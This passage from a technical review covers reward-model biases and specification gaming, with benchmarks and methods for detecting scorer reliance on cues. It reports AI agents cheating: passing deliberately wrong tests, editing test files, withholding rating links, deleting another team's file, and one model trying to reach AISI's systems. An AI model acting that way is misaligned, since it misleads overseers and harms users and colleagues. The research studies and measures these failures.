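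*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides evidence on the cause from models studied after training. The researchers count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but developers or users do not intend it. Five of the eight test settings involve no coding. In one of these, a customer service agent has to share a link that lets customers rate it, and the researchers measure how much more often it withholds the link from a hostile customer than from a friendly one. In a coding setting, one of the tests for a programming problem expects a wrong output, and a model games the specification if its program passes that test as well. All the frontier models tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

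The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent of its earlier value. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

This links cheating in deployment to training, but it doesn't show that a faulty reward caused the cheating. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have gamed similar tasks during training, or they may have generalised from harmless ones. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into the more complicated tasks to cheat. The paper does cite one case with a more direct link, in which Anthropic attributes Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code for particular tests at least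 partly to training that rewarded that habit.

### What a cheating rate measures

The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's "Reward Hacking" benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate is 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest is 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The uncertainty is considerable. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

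Faisal reports that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was bad behaviour, but it didn't involve a reward model overrating a surface property of an answer.

The benchmark records what agents do and does not test the scorers that trained them. A high rate of cheating could come from a badly written reward, a biased scorer or poor generalisation from a correct reward. A low rate does not show that the scorer ignores spurious features. A model trained against a scorer that favours long answers could still score 0.8 per cent, because wordy answers don't count as cheating. Developers could also have trained the model specifically not to cheat without correcting the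 scorer's bias towards length.

Cheating rates also depend on what an agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. These differences come from the agents' circumstances, so they are not evidence of a difference between the scorers used in training.

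The definition of cheating also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any attempt at a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, whether or not it succeeds. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concludes that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour, but it does not say which part of training is responsible.

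*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents tools and natural opportunities for shortcuts, and reports reward hacking rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants detectable exploits in computer tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one, without relying on human inspection or an LLM judge, both of which can make mistakes.

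### Scorers, rubrics and beliefs about graders

Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes its behaviour. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation from a gap between the design and revealed objectives. This distinction is useful because a learned scorer can itself be called a specification, which would otherwise seem to make every policy that pads its answers a case of specification gaming.

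The reward model is the policy's design objective. It differs from what the developers want, so the padding policy is gaming a specification. But the reward model is also trained, and its own design objective is to fit the annotators' choices. If the annotators like long answers, the reward model has correctly learned a faulty objective. If they don't care about length and the correct answers merely happened to be long, the objective was sound, but the reward model learned to reward length instead of correctness. The CoinRun agent failed in the same way. Langosco and colleagues also note this resemblance between goal misgeneralisation and reliance on unreliable features in supervised learning.

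One padded answer can therefore involve both misgeneralisation by the scorer and specification gaming by the policy. The comparison with CoinRun fails, however, if the scorer cannot recognise correctness at all, because Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the ability to do the intended task.

Rubric-based rewards combine a written rule with a learned judge. Suppose a rubric awards a point for naming the cause of colds. An answer that names viruses and then recommends amoxicillin earns the point because the rubric requires too little. If the judge also gives the point to the bare phrase "Thought process:", it has misapplied the rubric. Developers can tell these problems apart by having a careful person apply the same rubric, since that person would give the point only to the first answer. Rewriting the rubric would fix the first problem but might not fix the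 second.

A policy may also act on beliefs about its scorer. In one auditing experiment, researchers taught a language model false beliefs about what reward models score highly. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) summarises the auditors' task as uncovering 52 hidden reward-model biases, and reports that not every team succeeded even after tens of hours of work. A model with such beliefs could develop a habit that no real scorer rewards. An odd habit in a policy is therefore a reason to test the scorer, but it doesn't prove that the scorer rewards the habit.

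A model's beliefs about how it is scored also make it harder to distinguish gaming a task from exploiting a training reward. If a model worked out how its training assigned reward and cared about getting it, earning reward would itself be a task the model could game. The model would then flatter deliberately to get a high score, whereas a policy can also learn to flatter simply because training reinforced it.

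### Sorting cases by what the policy exploits

In their survey, Wang and colleagues propose a different scheme with four levels, based on which part of the system the policy exploits.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | Padding or flattery |
| Representation | Shortcuts that the evaluator can't distinguish from real work | A guessed answer with invented reasoning |
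| Evaluator | Weaknesses in a reward model, judge or verifier | An empty opening phrase that a judge accepts |
| Environment | Tools, tests, logs or the channels through which people observe | Edited test files |

This scheme is a practical guide to where a developer should look for problems. Spurious features of answers belong mainly on the feature level, and test editing clearly belongs on the environment level. But CoinRun doesn't fit naturally on any level, because the agent exploits nothing when it runs past the coin and loses the reward. The scheme also puts padding on the same level whether annotators like long answers or length was merely correlated with correctness in the data, although these two faults need different fixes.

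The survey describes an escalation in which policies move from exploiting surface features towards exploiting the environment as they become more capable and optimisation intensifies. Older examples don't fit that order well. The survey places camera-angle tricks on the environment level, yet Dharna and colleagues describe one from 2017, long before today's language models. A robot was being trained to grasp objects using the judgements of people who watched it on video. It learned instead to put its claw in the camera's line of sight, where viewers mistook the overlap for a grip. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues to help viewers judge depth.

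## How can one test whether a scorer relies on a particular cue?

The most obvious test is to compare the average scores of answers with the cue and answers without it. The difference also depends on which answers are chosen, so it can greatly overstate or understate how much the scorer relies on the cue.

### Comparing averages

In the earlier example of 100 answers, a perfect marker's scores averaged 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, because more of the long answers were correct. Comparing these averages suggests that length adds 0.6 points to a score, even though the marker ignores length. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

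The comparison can also miss a real bias. Suppose a scorer gives an answer 1 point for being correct and 0.6 points for being long, and 10 of the 50 long answers in the collection are correct, compared with 40 of the 50 short ones. Long answers average 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and short ones also average 0.8, so length appears to have no effect.

Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. In their example, the most negative texts in a collection also have more typos and sloppier formatting, so comparing texts by sentiment partly measures the effect of those flaws. Versions of the method are still in use. Yang and colleagues, for example, judged how sensitive their scorer was to length by averaging the scores of preferred maths solutions within length bands. Including only preferred solutions removes some of the difference in quality, but longer solutions may still be more complete.

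### The treatment effect of a cue

A developer needs to know how much an answer's score would change if only the cue changed. The average change is the treatment effect defined earlier, $\mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$, also called the average treatment effect (ATE). But the data normally contain only one version of each answer, either with the cue or without it. Medical researchers have the same difficulty because they cannot observe one patient both with and without a drug.

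Adding a cue and removing it can have effects of different sizes. Suppose padding short answers would raise their scores by 0.6 on average, while trimming long ones would lower theirs by only 0.1. If half the answers are long, the average treatment effect (ATE) is 0.35. The 0.6 is more relevant to a developer whose policy currently writes short answers, because the policy could gain that much by padding. Reber and colleagues therefore define separate effects for answers that already have the feature and answers that lack it, and they found that the two can differ substantially.

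### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), uses a language model to rewrite an answer so that the cue changes. To test whether the scorer relies on length, the developer gives GPT-4o a long answer and asks for a shorter one with nothing else changed. But GPT-4o also corrects spelling, tidies the layout and smooths the tone, and the scorer may respond to any of these changes.

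RATE deals with this by asking for a second rewrite, which makes the shortened answer long again. The developer then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites. For an answer $y$ that started with the feature, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\left(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\right) - R\left(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\right)$$

where $R$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt, $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ means "rewrite $y$ without the feature" and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ means "rewrite $y$ with it". Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so both have corrected spelling, and the correction drops out of the difference. Averaging $\delta$ over many answers gives the treatment effect. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

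They tested the method on a feature that should not matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30 per cent of the words in reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. The table shows one review and both of its rewrites.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see smoe of…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
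| Rewrite ("Great to see some of…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back ("It was great to see some of…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, the effect of starting with a vowel appears to be −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, a large penalty that comes entirely from the typos. With two rewrites, the effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct.

One of the paper's examples for length shows the same thing without planted errors. A short, lower-case answer about the history of shooting games scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer, neater version scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version gives length an effect of 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007. Most of the apparent effect of length in this case came from tidier writing.

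### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos does not violate this assumption if GPT-4o is equally likely to do it when lengthening an answer as when shortening one. But if GPT-4o adds useful facts when lengthening and drops them when shortening, the assumption fails and the estimate for length includes the value of those facts.

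The second assumption is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the feature and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and one for the incidental changes. This rules out interactions between the two. Suppose length adds 0.5 points to an untidy answer, and tidying adds 1 point to a long answer but 0.2 to a short one. RATE compares a tidy long answer with a tidy short one and gets 0.5 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.3. That is the correct effect of length for tidy answers, but the developer asked about the untidy originals, for which it is 0.5.

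Neither assumption is certain to hold for a given cue and rewriter, so Reber and colleagues tested the method where they knew what the result should be. As they increased the share of words with typos in the vowel experiment, the naive and one-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model, because its output should depend on a review's sentiment and hardly at all on its length. They selected reviews so that the correlation between length and positive sentiment rose from zero to perfect. The naive estimate rose steeply and the one-rewrite estimate fell below zero, but the RATE estimate barely changed.

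Even when a scorer's true response to a feature is unknown, developers can test an estimate of that feature's effect by varying how strongly the feature correlates with another one in the test data. The effect on a fixed scorer should not depend on this correlation. When Reber and colleagues varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in a set of rated answers, the naive estimate for helpfulness grew with the correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant. An estimate that changes a lot probably reflects something other than the feature's effect.

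Later papers handle rewriting errors differently. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns a separate variable for the changes that all the rewrites share, so that it doesn't count them as part of the cue. *VoirDire* (2026) separates accidental changes to the content being evaluated from other unintended changes. It concludes that checks on the rewrites need not remove every error, as long as the errors are small compared with the intended change.

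Some features also have no sensible opposite. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a more negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". It also sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. No formula corrects for these failures, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites.

### How much of length bias is real

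Reber and colleagues applied both methods to several leading reward models of the time. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also compared a well-known scorer with a later one designed to correct several biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had looked, and the new scorer may have started to penalise complexity.

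This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated the effect of length, but it doesn't show that length has no effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues built the pairs for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with RATE's double rewrite, and their reward models still scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time. RATE does not measure how often the longer version was better, so it can't show whether that figure is too high.

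### Comparing the scorer with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by showing the same pairs to people. For length, lists and jargon, they used 100 questions that users had asked chatbots. For flattery, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, because a chatbot can agree only with someone who has taken a position. For vagueness, they used questions about language research, where a good answer has to be specific.

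They report two measures. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with the cue minus the score of the version without it in pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the version with the cue and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\right|$$

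where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Skew is how often the scorer chooses the version with the cue. Miscalibration is how often the scorer and the human majority choose differently.

A scorer can choose the flattering answer as often as people do and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Suppose that, out of four pairs, a scorer chooses the flattering answer in pairs 1 and 2, and people choose it in pairs 3 and 4. Both have a skew of 50 per cent, yet they disagree every time. The actual results for flattery were similar. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6 per cent of pairs.

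Without the human votes, a developer would rank the five cues in the wrong order. The preference for lists would look like the worst bias, although people liked lists too. The reward models chose the jargon-filled version 47.5 per cent of the time, which looks almost neutral, but people chose it only 20.9 per cent of the time. If the two sets of choices had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 48 per cent of pairs. They differed on over 50 per cent, so on jargon the reward models matched people's choices no better than chance. For length, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 per cent of the time.

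The human votes are noisy, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues publish an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the lowest possible value is 66.7 per cent. The rate for length was 71.9 per cent, so all three people agreed on only about 16 per cent of the pairs. Three coin tosses would all match 25 per cent of the time, although the voters could also choose a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The researchers themselves judged vagueness, and all three agreed on about 57 per cent of the pairs. Because the majority on length was so often decided by one vote, a scorer could hardly match it every time, so the results for jargon and vagueness are more convincing than those for length and flattery.

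The vagueness result has a different weakness. In the paper's example, the specific answer is written in paragraphs and the vague one as a series of labelled points. These scorers nearly always score lists higher, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may come from the list format. The double rewrite does not remove this effect, because the instruction to cover many aspects briefly tends to produce a list and the instruction to go deeper into one aspect does not. The incidental change in format therefore depends on the direction of the rewrite, which violates RATE's first assumption.

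### From the training data to the scorer

In the training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for lists. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites similarly modest imbalances for length, with the longer answer winning 56 to 63 per cent of the time across open preference datasets.

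Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how strongly the presence of a cue correlated with a response being chosen in the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavoured the cues, and +0.36 for a reward model, which favoured them. The researchers conclude that scorers turn small regularities in the training data into stronger preferences. This fits the two-weight example, where a prominent feature takes some of the weight that belongs to correctness, but a correlation between the data and the scorer's behaviour cannot establish the cause.

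Retraining is a more direct test. The researchers found training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, asked GPT-4o to add the cue to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each cue. For lists and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples. If the imbalance in the data causes the preference for a cue, adding rejected answers that contain the cue should weaken that preference. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

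| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Retraining reduced the skew for every cue, so changing the training data changes the preference. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But only vagueness and jargon show a clear improvement in agreement with people. The original scorers already chose lists about as often as people did, so a developer who looked only at their high skew for lists would have tried to correct a preference that readers share.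 Retraining pushed the scorers below people's rate because the cue is on the losing side of every added pair, which teaches the scorer to penalise it.

GPT-4o also wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs from the same rewriting instructions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from recognising how GPT-4o adds jargon, and a test with human-written jargon would be more demanding.

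### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

Building pairs and collecting votes for every cue is slow, so many developers use ready-made benchmarks. The usual one, RewardBench, tests whether a scorer picks the better of two answers. A high score can mislead because in all its maths pairs, the correct answer puts the final result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong answer puts it under the heading "# Answer". A scorer could get every maths pair right by looking for the box. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) repeats this criticism and describes RewardBench scores as close to the maximum, but still uses the benchmark because it remains popular.

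In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases, and others are specific to code, maths or safety. The researchers required the scorer to keep the same ranking after an edit, on the grounds that an edit to both answers affects both equally. They did not require the score to stay the same, because quotation marks around an answer arguably make it slightly worse.

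The table gives results for one of the ten models they tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Add the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Add "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
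| Swap the answer formats in the maths pairs | 95% | 73% |

In the two rows about comments, accuracy doesn't change when both programs carry the same comment, but the scorer picks the wrong program nearly four times out of five when the comments differ. A developer who saw only the first result might conclude that the scorer ignores comments. Any bonus or penalty for a cue cancels if both answers have the cue, so a test for reliance on it must put it on one answer only. Most of the 28 edits change both answers in the same way. They measure how fragile a scorer is, and a scorer with a strong bias towards length could pass many of them.

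The level of accuracy after the edit also matters. A fall towards 50 per cent, as with the lookalike letters, may only mean that the scorer can no longer read the text. A fall to 22 per cent means that the scorer is responding systematically to the comments. In the maths test, the scorer still recognises most correct answers, at 73 per cent, but some of its original 95 per cent came from the format.

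These models led RewardBench in December 2024, so the figures describe an older generation. The comparison between models is probably more durable. The dedicated reward model that was most accurate before the edits was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28. Other researchers have since reused the edits, including Srivastava and colleagues, who used them to compare their own training method with earlier ones.

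### Setting style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately puts the cue on one of two answers. It starts from 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most cases, so the scorer can't pick the right one by detecting the better writer. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a good answer, and people confirmed that the error was there.

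Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in the three "Normal" ones, and the less elaborate style in the three "Hard" ones. A scorer that ignored length and formatting would be equally accurate on all three groups, so the gap between Easy and Hard measures its reliance on style.

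In one example, a one-sentence answer that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as a thought experiment about quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

The table combines results from Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *Patterning in Practice*. The last column is Easy minus Hard.

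| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| The same, with more training data (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |
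| Gemma 2 9B scorer, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| The same, with reweighted training data (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |

In 2024 the scorer with the best average did worse than chance on Hard comparisons. By 2025 the best scorer of the same size got 93.5 per cent of them right. Its developers trained it on 26 million carefully selected pairs, plus others whose labels they had reversed. The problem persists among scorers trained on older data, as the 2026 Gemma model shows.

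Average accuracy shows little of this. Reweighting the Gemma scorer's training data cut the gap by more than half but barely changed the average, from 66.9 to 66.4. The researchers chose the weights using the scorer's losses on these same three kinds of comparison, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a similar one on an unrelated test.

A negative gap is also a bias. SOLAR does better when the right answer is the plainer one, so it appears to penalise elaborate style. A small gap does not rule out bias, since Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that several newer scorers penalise wordy answers to maths questions when correctness is held fixed.

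In RM-Bench, an answer's style is confounded with how many times it has been rewritten, a flaw that RATE was designed to avoid. The Markdown answers are GPT-4o's originals, the plain ones have been rewritten once, and the concise ones twice. The concise answers are also summaries and may omit useful steps. The effect of these differences is probably small compared with a gap of 40 points, but it could matter for a gap of 4 points.

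Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench accuracy predicts how a policy behaves, using four reward models trained on different data and the policies trained against them. Policies showed less style bias when their reward models were more accurate on Hard chat comparisons. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from only four reward models.

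### A test protocol

A developer who suspects that a scorer relies on a particular cue can test this by combining these methods in five steps. Finding unsuspected cues takes other techniques.

1. Name the criterion and the cue precisely. For medical questions, the criterion might be correctness and the cue might be filler sentences. "Length" is too broad, because an answer can also become longer by gaining a warning about side effects, which a patient may need.

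2. Hold the criterion fixed. Choose questions with answers that someone can check, and check both versions after rewriting. Discard any pair in which the rewrite introduced or removed an error. For a criterion such as clarity, which has no answer key, several people should confirm that the two versions are equally good.

3. Vary the cue on one answer, using two rewrites so that incidental edits cancel. Measure the effect of an error in the same way, because the size of one effect means little without the other. If filler adds 0.4 points and an error costs 0.3, a padded wrong answer will usually beat a short correct one. If an error costs 3 points, the same bias will rarely change the winner. Report the share of pairs in which the score rose as well as the average change. With 100 pairs, that share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and with 1,000 about three.

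4. Compare the scorer with people on the same pairs. The useful question is whether the scorer favours the cue more often than people do, and in the same cases. One person's rate of disagreement with a majority of the others gives a realistic target, since no scorer can match a noisy vote perfectly. If people prefer an answer that contains an error, the answer key should overrule them.

5. Check what the scorer selects under best-of-N. Draw, say, 64 answers to each question from the policy, and see whether the selected answers have more of the cue than the rest. Then see whether correctness improves as N grows.

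For the last step, developers should compare answers to the same question. If they pool all the questions, a scorer will seem to favour length just because some questions need long answers. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length within each question, using 64 answers to each of 512 questions, and found an average strength of 0.10 across five scorers. Picking the highest-scoring answer magnifies the effect of this small correlation. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 64 answers scores about 2.3 standard deviations above average, so it will be about 0.23 standard deviations longer than average. If the standard deviation of length is 50 words, that is about 12 extra words. Longer answers may also be better, so developers have to track correctness too.

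*Skywork-Reward-V2* plots accuracy against N for its eight scorers on five difficult tasks. Accuracy kept improving with N in every case except for one small scorer on a set of science questions. If accuracy levels off or falls while the selected answers keep getting longer, that would suggest the scorer is selecting for length.

A language model that judges the selected answers may share the scorer's bias. Wu and colleagues trained one scorer to give paraphrases similar scores, then compared the answers it selected with those selected by another scorer. To allow for shared bias, they repeated the comparison using only pairs of answers that differed in length by at most three tokens, and the first scorer's selections still won 57 to 58 per cent of the time.

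Best-of-N can reveal only cues that the policy already produces. If none of the 64 answers flatters the user, the developer has to write some flattering ones and add them to the set.

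## How can one find cues that nobody suspected?

The test protocol starts with a named cue, so it can only test cues that somebody has already thought of. Zhao and colleagues did not learn that their judge accepted the phrase "Thought process:" on its own until a policy had exploited it. Almost any property of a text could affect its score, even the spacing between words, so nobody can list them all in advance.

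Researchers therefore first propose candidate cues, for example by looking at what high-scoring answers have in common, and then edit answers to confirm which candidates change the score. The second step uses counterfactual pairs, much as RATE does, so the new difficulty is proposing the right candidates.

### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are short enough, a computer can score all of them, so nobody has to propose cues to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models in the Llama 3 family and about 256,000 for those in the Gemma family.

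Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, with slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code last. Both also placed some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", among their lowest-scoring answers. The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalise these words themselves because they appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

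To see whether people share these rankings, the researchers compared them with rankings from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons between more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the visitors but averaged 6,591st across the reward models. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

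The scorers also tended to favour common words. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, eight of the ten scorers still gave higher scores to more frequent words when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but only two did when it asked for the best thing ever.

This method covers every one-token answer, but it is impractical for longer ones. With 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score, which finds extreme examples without covering all the possibilities. Real answers are also much longer than one word, so a low score for a word on its own doesn't show how much that word would matter in a paragraph.

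### Letting a language model propose cues

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a four-step process to search for cues in full-length answers. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time.

1. For each of 20 topics, several language models answered a set of questions and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring answers. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, because it might then have repeated the ones already in the literature.

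2. A language model rewrote answers to add or remove each feature with as few other changes as possible. The researchers measured the average change in score and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the feature. They were looking for features that the scorer rewarded and the judge disliked.

3. They kept the most promising features, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the test.

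4. They retested the survivors on new questions with rewriters from three companies, since a quirk of one rewriter is unlikely to appear in all three. They also removed duplicates and any features that people would not find undesirable.

This left 17 candidates from seven of the topics. On a final set of unseen questions, ten of the candidates had statistically significant effects on both the scorer and the judge.

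The strangest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words. The table shows how the search found this pattern for questions about the assistant's political opinions.

| Round | Feature | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
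| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The discovery began with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The scorer penalised typos and repeated words, so a search that tested only the first list of candidates would have found nothing here. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds of variation worked better than one large batch, although the researchers ran each strategy only once.

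The search also found that the scorer rewarded quotations attributed to a named official when users asked about made-up events. The researchers suspected a more general fault and themselves wrote a broader description, covering any invented but plausible detail. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answer with the added details only 15.6 per cent of the time. Invented details make an answer worse, so they are a causal feature that the scorer rewards when it should penalise it. A search may return only one instance of a broader problem, and someone has to read the examples to recognise that problem.

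Some cues matter only for certain questions. The same scorer favoured lists in how-to guides but not across answers to a broad mix of questions. Averaging over all questions could therefore hide a cue that strongly affects scores for one kind of request.

### Explaining why one answer won

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain a scorer's choices. Given a question and two answers, the explainer lists features, called mechanisms, that may have given one answer the higher score. It first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. It then proposed several mechanisms for each of 4,000 further pairs of answers, and the researchers tested every proposal with two edits. Adding the mechanism should raise the lower-scoring answer's score, and removing it should lower the higher-scoring answer's score. A final round of training made the explainer more likely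 to propose mechanisms that passed both tests.

For example, the explainer proposed that a scorer gives higher scores to answers that respond directly before giving context. In one pair of answers to "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the denial to the end of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both edits changed the scores as predicted, but this pattern is hardly a fault, since a reader with a false belief benefits from being corrected early.

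The two checks partly protect against side effects of rewriting. If the rewriter also tidied every text it edited, the scores would tend to rise after both edits, and the mechanism would fail the second check. The standard is still low, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of mechanisms would pass both checks. Mechanisms proposed by the trained explainers passed 38 to 48 per cent of the time across three scorers, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for those proposed by GPT-4o. Most explanations were therefore wrong or untestable by this standard, so developers should not rely on one without checking it.

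To look for biases, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both checks and the reward model had disagreed with the human label for that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered these mechanisms into six. The table illustrates the six with changes to a one-sentence answer about the accuracy a user can expect from an updated model (about 70 per cent).

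| Mechanism | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in other words |
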